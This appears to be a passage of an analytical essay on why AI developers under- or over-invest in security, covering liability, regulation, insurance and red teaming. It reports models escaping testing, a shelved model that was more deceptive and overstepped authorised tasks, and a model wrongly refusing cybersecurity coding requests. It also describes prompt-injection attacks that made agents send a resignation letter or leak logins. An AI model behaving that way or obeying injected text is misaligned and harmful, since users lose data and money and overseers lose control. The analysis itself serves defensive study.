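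Suppliers have reasons to pass responsibility to their users. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that software vendors had so far succeeded in "dumping" most software risks on others. Requiring the user to approve every payment an AI agent makes protects the user, but it also lets the supplier argue that the user agreed to the payment. Users who approve dozens of routine requests a day are unlikely to notice a malicious one.

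Contracts that limit liability can greatly reduce how much a supplier spends on security. Suppose an AI supplier's liability to each customer is limited to the $50,000 that customer paid in fees, and one flaw could cost 100 customers $10 million each. The supplier would bear $5 million of a $1 billion loss. With the same v and a as before, it would spend $216,000 on security and leave a 6.3% chance of a breach. If it bore the whole loss, it would spend about $4.4 million and reduce the chance to 0.45%.

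Anderson and Moore cite the legal principle that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. For AI agents, two parties can often manage it, because the developer can train the model to resist injections and the deployer can limit what the agent may do. If each independently stops 90% of attacks, 1% get through, but if each does less because it is counting on the other, and stops only half, 25% get through.

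### Whether customers and reputation correct the problem

Opet's letter is also evidence against the economic account, because it comes from a large buyer that wants security and can punish suppliers who don't provide it. Opet calls on suppliers to give security at least as much priority as launching new products and to demonstrate continuously that their controls work. Large British firms were also more likely to want AI companies to build in data protection and privacy (23%, compared with 11% of all firms). Suppliers that depend on big corporate customers may therefore have good reason to invest in security.

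Akerlof described ways that markets deal with hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying anything else the company sells. *Investing in Cybersecurity* accordingly counts revenue lost through a damaged reputation and the costs of successful lawsuits as part of a firm's own loss.

Reputation can help even if it doesn't make up for the whole externality. In the example where a firm bears $2 million of a $10 million loss, suppose a breach would also cost it $3 million in lost business. Its spending would rise from $100,000 to $216,000, which would eliminate about four-fifths of the combined avoidable cost to the firm and everyone else, even without counting the lost business as a cost.

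Microsoft, Anderson's main example of a company that shipped first, soon began to give security more attention. In July 2001 a worm called CodeRed spread through a flaw in its web server software. In January 2002, a month after Anderson presented the paper, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Kumar and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, report that the security process it then adopted cut the number of reported vulnerabilities by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista. But Microsoft already dominated its market, so the episode also fits Anderson and Moore's claim that platform companies turn to security after they dominate their market.

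Retaliation works only if customers notice a failure, blame the right company and can switch to another provider. Even JPMorganChase may have limited power, since Opet complains that organisations have little choice but to rely on a few leading providers.

Large AI developers bear some of the risk themselves. They run their own models on valuable code and data, and a thief could copy a model that was expensive to build. If the economic account is right, developers should guard against theft more carefully than they protect other people from the harm caused by jailbreaks.

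Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction are a difficult case for the economic account. Most victims of such a weapon would never have paid Anthropic anything, so a company that considered only its direct losses would have spent very little on the classifiers. Anthropic nevertheless built them and kept improving them. It may have feared for its reputation or expected regulation, and both motives fit the economic account. Its managers may also have cared about the victims, which the account leaves out because it assumes that a firm counts only its own costs.

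## The view that leading developers already take attacks seriously

Some people cite Anthropic's classifiers as part of a broader argument that the evidence of neglect no longer describes the most important companies. Frontier developers employ specialists to attack their models, publish how often the attacks succeed, and sometimes change a product because of the results. People who hold this view accept that prompt injection is unsolved, but they blame the difficulty of the problem rather than a lack of effort.

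### Red teams, bounties and safety frameworks

In 2020 only six of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to attacks on models. Five years later, Google DeepMind (2025) described a Security and Privacy Research team that specialises in protecting its models from deliberate attacks, and an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini. OpenAI uses several AI monitors to block prompt injections, partly because it can update them quickly against new attacks. It also pays outside researchers who demonstrate a realistic way for an injection to expose users' data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection, even though it covers only an update to two existing models.

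The leading developers have also written safety frameworks that tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities are. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, is built around levels of capability at which a model could pose a severe risk without added protection.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. With the right tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework therefore required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored every session in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that did not comply.

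A company loses research time when it pauses work, so a pause is better evidence of its priorities than a statement of concern. But OpenAI began tightening these controls only after its models had escaped from testing and attacked other organisations, and the monitoring is mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself.

Outside testers can also get a model changed before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether OpenAI's next flagship model would help people evade biological screening. SecureBio received access on October 26 and found that an early version rarely refused when the separate classifiers were switched off, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had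 refused throughout, so OpenAI fixed one layer of defence even though the others were already blocking these requests. It released the model on November 17. Because the fix was quick, the episode doesn't show whether OpenAI would have postponed the launch for a fix that took longer.

### ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on October 21, 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) presented it as a step towards "a true super-assistant". In agent mode, ChatGPT could click and type on websites for the user, including sites where the user was logged in. Nolan (2025) reported in *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* that the launch put OpenAI in more direct competition with Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, which already had an AI browser called Comet.

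The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post on X. He expected attackers to spend significant time and resources on exploiting it. He listed OpenAI's precautions, which included extensive red-teaming, training that rewarded the model for ignoring malicious instructions, and systems to detect and block attacks. Users could choose a logged-out mode that kept the agent away from their accounts. On sensitive sites, a "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user left the tab.

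The programmer Simon Willison tested Watch Mode on GitHub and a banking site. It did not seem to start on either, and Atlas kept working after Willison switched to another application. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) credited OpenAI with serious effort but thought it unfair to leave users to decide when the logged-in mode was safe. Other people soon demonstrated attacks. In one that Nolan describes, a button on a web page made the agent replace the user's clipboard contents with a malicious link, which the user might later paste and open.

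Two months after the launch, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write injections by rewarding it when they worked. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator returns the browser agent's likely reasoning and actions in full. The attacker uses this feedback to revise the injection several times before producing a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they can't see the agent's full reasoning.

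One of the attacks it found starts with an email planted in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this and gave it to all Atlas users. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people.

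The post gave no attack success rate from before or after the update, so users couldn't tell how much safer Atlas had become. Some experts doubted the approach. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen said that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wanted much clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow.

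OpenAI moved somewhat in that direction in 2026. In March it began to treat prompt injection like the social engineering that fraudsters use on employees (Lang, 2026, *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks*). Companies don't expect employees to spot every fraud, so they also limit what a deceived employee can do. In June OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Lockdown Mode that turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research so that an injection can't use them to steal data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Users choose whether to give up these capabilities for security. Researchers later bypassed Lockdown Mode using pop-ups, and OpenAI had to patch it (TechRadar, November 2026, *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*).

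By then Atlas no longer existed. OpenAI had announced in July that it would shut the browser down on August 9 and, according to its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, move the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to a plan to combine several products into one desktop app and catch up with Anthropic, rather than to security. The new app could log in to accounts and download files, and it had its own password manager.

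OpenAI launched this app on the same day as its GPT-5.6 models. In OpenAI's tests, injections hidden in outside content succeeded against one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 3.77% of attempts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate fell to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra in September. By the end of that month, OpenAI was using Astra to power always-on agents called "dots".

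Both sides can cite this history. If prompt injection will never be fully solved, a company that waits for a full solution will never release a browser agent. Because OpenAI runs the service centrally, it can look for new attacks across all its users and block them quickly. Willison counted this as a real advantage. As of November 2025, OpenAI had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale.

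But OpenAI could have released only the logged-out mode at first and added access to users' accounts once attacks succeeded less often. Instead, it offered that access from the first day and advised people to avoid it when they didn't need it. The evidence suggests that OpenAI worked hard on security once it had decided to launch. Apart from the confirmation requests and Watch Mode, there is little sign that the risk of attack affected when OpenAI launched the agent or how much access it gave the agent.

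### Releases that Apple and OpenAI held back

In June 2024 Apple presented a more personal Siri that would find information in a user's messages and email and act across apps. It postponed these features in March 2025. Its statement, reproduced in TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025), said they would take longer than Apple had thought and gave no security reason, so the delay is not clear evidence that Apple put security ahead of capability.

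The security explanation came from a commentator, Willison (2025), who wrote the day after the statement in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, "I have a hunch that this delay might relate to security." The hunch was reasonable because the new Siri would have had access to private data and messages from strangers, as well as the ability to act.

Apple itself attributed the delay to quality. According to a leaked account quoted in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025), Apple's Siri chief said at an internal meeting that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. In June 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025) that the first design could not reach the quality customers expected, so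 Apple had moved to a second. An assistant that fails at least a fifth of the time isn't ready for release, however secure it is. Apple didn't give security as a reason, though it may have been one.

Peng and colleagues nevertheless state as fact that successful prompt injections have delayed the deployment of AI agents, citing a 2025 text by Willison. The post about Siri could not support that claim.

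Apple did mention hijacking a year later, in a different dispute. Its *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that the new assistant would not come to iPhones in the European Union, because the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European competition law, would require Apple to give rival assistants similar access to users' phones. Apple pointed out that researchers had already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. It had proposed introducing an intermediary over 18 months to control rivals' access, but by its account the European Commission refused.

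The risk is real, but Apple also benefits from keeping competitors' assistants off its phones. It still planned to release its own on iPhones outside the EU and on Macs within it, so it evidently did not consider that assistant too easy to hijack. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* noted in June 2026 that the new Siri combined the same dangerous abilities and that no independent researchers had tested it in real use.

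In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

This is strong evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch at OpenAI, despite the pressure that former employee David Robinson described. But the reported failures did not depend on an attacker, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back a model that behaves well until somebody hijacks it. The two problems overlap, since a model that respects the limits of its task may also do less damage when an injection misleads it. Still, the system card for the earlier GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI treated them differently. An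 alignment evaluation could block the model even from internal use, whereas the robustness chapter gives no attack success rate that would have stopped the release.

### Attack rates for the latest models

The developers' published results have improved quickly. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Claude Fable 5, achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's system card, gives a success rate for attacks on coding agents. OpenAI published a result for jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks. The most detailed recent figures for Google come from Kurakin and colleagues, who ran attacks using cooperating AI agents.

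| Model | Attack | What the rate counts | Success rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Injections in outside content, written by OpenAI's automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% | 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attempts by the user to override the developer's instructions | Average per attempt | 0.01% | About 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's injections | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% | 27.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
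| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks | Requests not refused | 8.5% | 41% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Adaptive injections against a coding agent | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | 2.09% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Injections by 16 cooperating AI agents | At least one success in up to 320 attempts | 34% | – |

The two figures of 8.5% come from unrelated tests. Comparisons are fairly informative within a row but not between companies. For example, Gemini's 34% and Astra's 0.21% don't show which is safer. If each attempt on Astra independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 320 attempts would succeed 49% of the time, though real attempts are not independent and the attackers differed. Kurakin and colleagues also tested the Gemini model by itself, whereas Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards on.

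Anthropic's 0.41% could be a share of attempts or of scenarios. If it is of attempts, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is of scenarios, the coding agent withstood the attacks in almost all of them. Anthropic's record on the Gray Swan benchmark also dates from three months before OpenAI published Astra's result, so buyers can't use it to judge which company leads now.

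Even comparisons within a row can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests uses prompts that its attackers designed to break earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that those models were bound to do worse. It took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist one attacker.

The improvement against injections is still large. The attack success rate fell 18-fold within months, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The criminal in the earlier example pays $150 for a tool and earns $50 per hijacked agent. If that tool is as good as OpenAI's own attacker, the criminal would have broken even after reaching about 80 agents at the older rate and would need about 1,430 at the newer one, which is still a small number of addresses for a mass email.

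*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card from September 2026, reports that these newer models resist indirect injection better. Anthropic's gains have sometimes come with more refusals. The company found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injections better than its predecessor but wrongly refused more requests in coding tests related to cybersecurity.

### Differences between companies in outside tests

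Developers choose which of their own results to publish, so tests that treat several companies' models alike are a useful check. In Chen and colleagues' test of browser agents, a persistent attacker succeeded about three times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2 as against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with GPT-5.5 in between. The gaps would probably be smaller if all frontier developers gave these attacks equally effective attention. But the models differed in age, and Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon.

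A company's response to a reported flaw is another measure of how seriously it takes attacks. In June 2026 the security company LayerX disclosed an attack on six AI browsing products, including Atlas and Comet (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). A malicious web page posed as a puzzle that gave points for wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent accepted these rules, the page directed it to another page, where it gave away the user's login details.

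LayerX told the companies about the flaw between October 2025 and January 2026. By the time LayerX disclosed it publicly, OpenAI had fixed Atlas and Perplexity had closed the report without acting. *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (文少, 2026) reports that Anthropic had tried to fix its Claude extension for Chrome, but LayerX found that the attack still worked. Anthropic, which did best in Chen and colleagues' test, therefore did worse than OpenAI here. One flaw is a small sample, and LayerX is a security vendor describing its own discovery.

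Some companies have published much less. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, which critics considered a breach of its public commitments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* from February 2026 gives some internal safety results only as changes from an earlier model. A fall of two percentage points in the failure rate, for example, could be from 50% to 48% or from 3% to 1%. Yet Kurakin and colleagues are unusually frank about the model's weaknesses in their report on Gemini 4 Argon, so a brief model card does not always mean a company has done little testing.

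xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes input filters and a fixed text that reminds the model of xAI's safety policy. A reminder is a weak defence on its own. The card is more than a year old, however, so xAI's present practice may be better.

### Which attacks get the resources

The safety frameworks focus on misuse that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Mowshowitz's outline of the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) places jailbreak robustness under the safeguards against these dangers. Developers therefore use trained refusals, separate classifiers and sometimes outside testers against jailbreaks that produce instructions for a weapon. They probably, and rightly, pay much less attention to jailbreaks that make a chatbot swear.

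Leading developers now also put substantial resources into defending customers' agents against attacks. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker, and both OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly measure their models' vulnerability to prompt injections. This work fits both concern for users and the economic account, since the attacks threaten products that the companies want to sell. OpenAI's encryption of Astra's files also fits the economic account, because it protects the company itself from theft.

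The robustness chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card covers only jailbreaks and prompt injection, and leaves out older kinds of attack such as evasion of image classifiers and data poisoning. Evasion matters less to a company that sells chatbots and agents, but poisoning should matter to any developer of language models. OpenAI filters its training data, and it may look for poisoning without describing how.

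Ordinary software flaws can also undo the work of securing the model. In October 2026 the security company Parameter Labs showed that a shared ChatGPT link could steal the private data of any signed-in user who opened it. The attack exploited the web page around the model without needing to fool the model. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $5,000. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) considered the payment a bit cheap for such a serious flaw.

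### Budgets, staff and authority

That $5,000 is one of the few dollar amounts in the public record. When developers describe their defences, they seldom say how many people work on attacks or what share of spending goes to that work. OpenAI's "thousands of hours" of red-teaming against prompt injection could be a small effort, since 5,000 hours is less than a year's work for three people. OpenAI also reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra's use of tools, but gives no figure.

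Even a complete budget would be hard to interpret. OpenAI builds its automated attackers from its most capable models, so spending on capability also improves its security tests. A small team with such tools may find more flaws than a large one without them. If a developer doubled its security budget while its spending on new models grew fivefold, security spending would have shrunk relative to spending on new models, even as the attack rates fell.

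It also isn't publicly known whether Stuckey, who clearly understood the risk of prompt injection, had the authority to delay the launch of Atlas.

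## Whether law, liability, insurance and buyers change the priority

Each explanation of weak security suggests a different remedy. If developers don't know the risk, somebody should teach them. If attackers are rare, companies can wait until losses appear. If defences cost too much, researchers should look for cheaper ones. The economic explanation implies that these remedies won't be enough while neglecting security is profitable, so lawmakers, courts, insurers or customers have to make it more expensive.

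### What changed Microsoft's priorities

The best-known precedent is Microsoft's change after the Code Red worm of 2001, which spread by exploiting a one-line error in web server software that ran by default. A second worm, Nimda, attacked the same software in September, and the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives. In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features, and the company began a two-month halt on new development.

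Kumar and colleagues recount that Microsoft paired security experts with developers during the halt. Their work grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding flaws before a product reaches customers. Kumar and colleagues cite a 91% fall in reported vulnerabilities from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005, as well as the 45% fall from Windows XP to Vista. By their count, 122 organisations, including Google and IBM, had adopted the process in some form.

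The figures cover two pairs of products, and Microsoft employees chose to cite them. The number of reported flaws also depends on how many people look for them, but a 91% fall is hard to explain by reporting alone. The improvement took years. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread through SQL Server 2000 by exploiting a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier.

No law required the halt, and software licences usually excluded liability for such losses. Microsoft's customers could see the damage, knew whose product had failed and had another web server, Apache, to switch to. The episode suggests that buyers can change a company's priorities without help from regulators. But waiting for losses to prompt the change meant that customers suffered two worms first.

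AI developers are in a different position from Microsoft. Code Red defaced websites, but a hijacked agent may leave only a normal-looking log entry, so customers may never learn that they have a reason to complain. Microsoft could also fix the faulty line of code, whereas no single line makes a language model obey injected text. A two-month halt was unlikely to lose Microsoft many customers because it dominated its main market, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have close rivals.

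Much of the process could still carry over. Kumar and colleagues propose a shared catalogue of attacks on models, red teams independent of the developers, and a system for tracking and scoring flaws, none of which requires a perfect defence. They also point out that ordinary security guidance takes account of consequences. For example, a weak random-number generator is unacceptable for protecting secrets but fine for numbering a computer's processes. By the same reasoning, a model that is too easily hijacked to be trusted with payments may be safe enough to sort holiday photographs.

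### Binding rules in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. It specifically mentions data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

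These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline. High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, has until 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include the cybersecurity requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including cybersecurity requirements*.

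The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. These are real obstacles, since Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and a company can't easily tell what that means without a standard. But the delay also gives developers who expect compliance to be expensive a reason to launch before December 2027, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless the provider later changes the design significantly.

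The Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with simulated attacks and protect them from break-ins. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. One way to comply is to follow a code of practice, whose drafters call its safety and security chapter the best framework of its kind in the world (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). They are judging their own work, but they also admit to difficult trade-offs. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

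It is hard to tell how much these duties have changed what developers do. OpenAI and Anthropic employed red teams and published safety frameworks before August 2025, and both had commercial reasons to continue. The law probably matters more for developers that would otherwise test little, and for leading developers when testing threatens a launch. European law can at least raise awareness. Practitioners said GDPR had done so in studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed.

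### Voluntary standards in the United Kingdom

The British government has relied on persuasion. Its voluntary AI Security Code of Practice has 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models, and formed the basis of EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI that is also voluntary.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services, conducted from November 2025 to January 2026. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports that 92% knew of the code and 86% of the standard. Half mentioned the code, without being prompted, as a guide they used. Those who knew of the documents expected them to have a moderate influence on their own services (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 10). Some who gave high scores said the principles matched what they already did.

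High awareness of the code among security companies doesn't mean their potential customers follow it. In DSIT's late-2025 survey of ordinary businesses, only 24% of those using, adopting or considering AI had practices for managing its security risks. DSIT concludes that wider uptake may need awareness campaigns, incentives or enforcement aimed at technology producers and their customers.

### The White House accord

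The leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

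The accord hardly addresses attacks on AI systems. Its first layer, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), covers models' "capabilities and alignment" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Both parts concern what a model might do, without mentioning people who try to make it fail.

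An auditor could still interpret the text as covering some attacks. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon is a failure of biosecurity controls, and an agent that opens private files because of a prompt injection is accessing a system in an unintended way. The text would be much harder to apply to an attack that poisons a model's training data or copies the model through repeated queries. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls operate as intended, so a company that never intended to stop injections could pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader criticism that the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

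Dates followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to the following.

| Step for each company | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards | December 2026 |
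| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | January 2027 |

In early 2027 outsiders will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. They may not learn what the auditor found, and the audits have no deadline for completion. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices. The board committees may be more useful than the audits, because a committee that receives bad news directly could question a launch date that managers want to keep.

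An older pledge dealt with security more directly. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised internal and external security testing, partly by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). That pledge was also voluntary, and a company that breaks a promise of this kind, as critics thought Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, faces no fine. In the earlier example of two developers racing to launch, a penalty changed their behaviour only if it exceeded what each gained by shipping first, and the only penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment.

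The Trump administration also has a framework for frontier models that some call a de facto licensing system, and it could have more force than the accord. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) said that the government had not released the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Developers can't plan their defences around the framework if they don't know whether it applies to their models.

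### Liability for attacks

Unlike a safety rule, liability leaves the choice of defence to the company. A developer that must pay for losses can train a better model, restrict what an agent may do or delay the launch, whichever is cheapest.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its cybersecurity. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability on the grounds that an outsider exploited the defect. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, which matters because the victim of a hijacked agent usually can't see how the agent works.

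But the directive lets only individuals claim, and only for injury, damaged property and lost personal data. If a hijacked agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may be able to recover the cost of restoring them. A company whose hijacked agent sends money to a thief has to rely on its contract or on national law, and the contract may limit what the supplier owes. The directive is also too new to have changed security budgets.

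Even full liability gives companies less reason to spend on security if victims seldom win. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, a firm facing a 20% chance of a $10 million loss should optimally spend $347,000 on security. If only one victim in five can prove what happened, the firm expects to pay $2 million after a breach, and the optimal amount falls to $100,000. Rules that make companies keep records of what their agents did could therefore increase security spending without changing the law on damages.

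Courts may also place the loss on the deployer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger for wrong fare information from its website chatbot, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and the award was only about C$800. Still, the ruling would give deployers a reason to limit what their agents can promise or pay. Developers would face pressure only if deployers passed the cost on to them or changed supplier.

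American regulators might act without a new law. In a memo on existing government powers for regulating frontier AI, the Institute for Law & AI counts the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection authority among the more promising. That authority covers deceptive claims, so it would suit a case against a company that advertised an agent as secure without testing it. It is less suited to a case against a company like OpenAI, which warned users about prompt injection when it launched Atlas.

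### What insurers can demand

Insurance can weaken or strengthen security, depending on whether the premium reflects how secure the firm is. Suppose the same firm buys a policy that covers 80% of its $10 million loss. If the premium is the same however much the firm spends on security, the firm has only $2 million at stake, so it spends $100,000 and leaves a 10% chance of a breach. An insurer that expects this must charge at least $800,000 to cover its expected payout.

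Now suppose the insurer can observe the firm's security and sets the premium at 80% of the expected loss. Each dollar the firm spends on security lowers both its premium and its own share of the loss. The firm therefore spends $347,000, just as it would without insurance, and the chance of a breach falls to 4.5%. The combined cost of losses and security falls from $1.1 million to about $794,000. The insurer could spend up to about $306,000 a year inspecting the firm before the inspections cost more than they saved.

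That calculation favours insurance because it assumes inspection works. An insurer covering AI has the same trouble as a buyer in telling a robust model from a fragile one, and it has few past claims from which to estimate the chance of an attack.

Shared models also make losses harder to insure, because many customers can be hit at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will hardly ever receive more than 20. If all the customers use the same agent and one flaw exposes them all, the insurer has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of a $1 billion bill. The average loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but few insurers could survive losing $1 billion in one year.

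Some insurers have responded by withdrawing coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Exclusions may improve security, since a company that can't pass on a loss has more reason to prevent it. But a company that never reads the exclusion will behave as if it were insured, and a small company may go bankrupt before compensating the people it harmed.

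Insurers could instead make cover conditional on tests. One provider in DSIT's survey suggested that demand would grow if cyber insurers set security requirements, and another wanted premiums linked to penetration testing of ordinary software. Both sell the services that such conditions would require.

### What buyers ask for

Demand for AI security is small but growing. DSIT's researchers identified 66 British providers of AI security in one study and 111 in the next. Better searching may explain part of the increase, and the number of sellers doesn't show how much customers buy.

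In the survey, providers who saw strong interest most often attributed it to customers' fear of breaches, but over half mentioned regulation and just under half mentioned contracts. Where interest was weak, providers said that security was not a priority for the customer, that the customer underestimated the risk, or that the customer thought its existing measures were enough. When asked what would lead them to offer more AI security services, about 70% of providers chose much higher demand from clients. Fewer, 51%, chose legislation, even though security companies have reason to favour laws that make people buy security.

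Providers rated customers' interest in secure development at 7.2 out of 10, and in secure deployment, maintenance and disposal at 6.2. The lower score is unfortunate for companies that use agents, because limiting an agent's permissions, which is part of deployment, is one of the few strong defences they control.

Big customers can write their requirements into contracts. Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that software suppliers to the US government already had to undergo red teaming for critical security applications. Some British providers want public buyers to require the AI code in the way the government already requires Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate, for some contracts. JPMorganChase has cut off insecure software suppliers, according to its security chief's open letter. These buyers can change a supplier's priorities because they spend a lot and employ people who can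 judge what the supplier tells them. A five-person firm that subscribes to a chatbot has neither the budget nor the staff to do this, but it benefits if the supplier improves the same product for everyone.

Certificates could help smaller buyers. AIUC, a start-up, has published an AI audit standard, AIUC-1, developed with several AI companies and more than 250 executives from large American firms, according to Deutscher. A joint offering now combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security controls, and includes quarterly retests of AI agents. Such a certificate would let a supplier charge more for real security, provided that suppliers with weak agents can't get it too.

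### How outside pressure can fail

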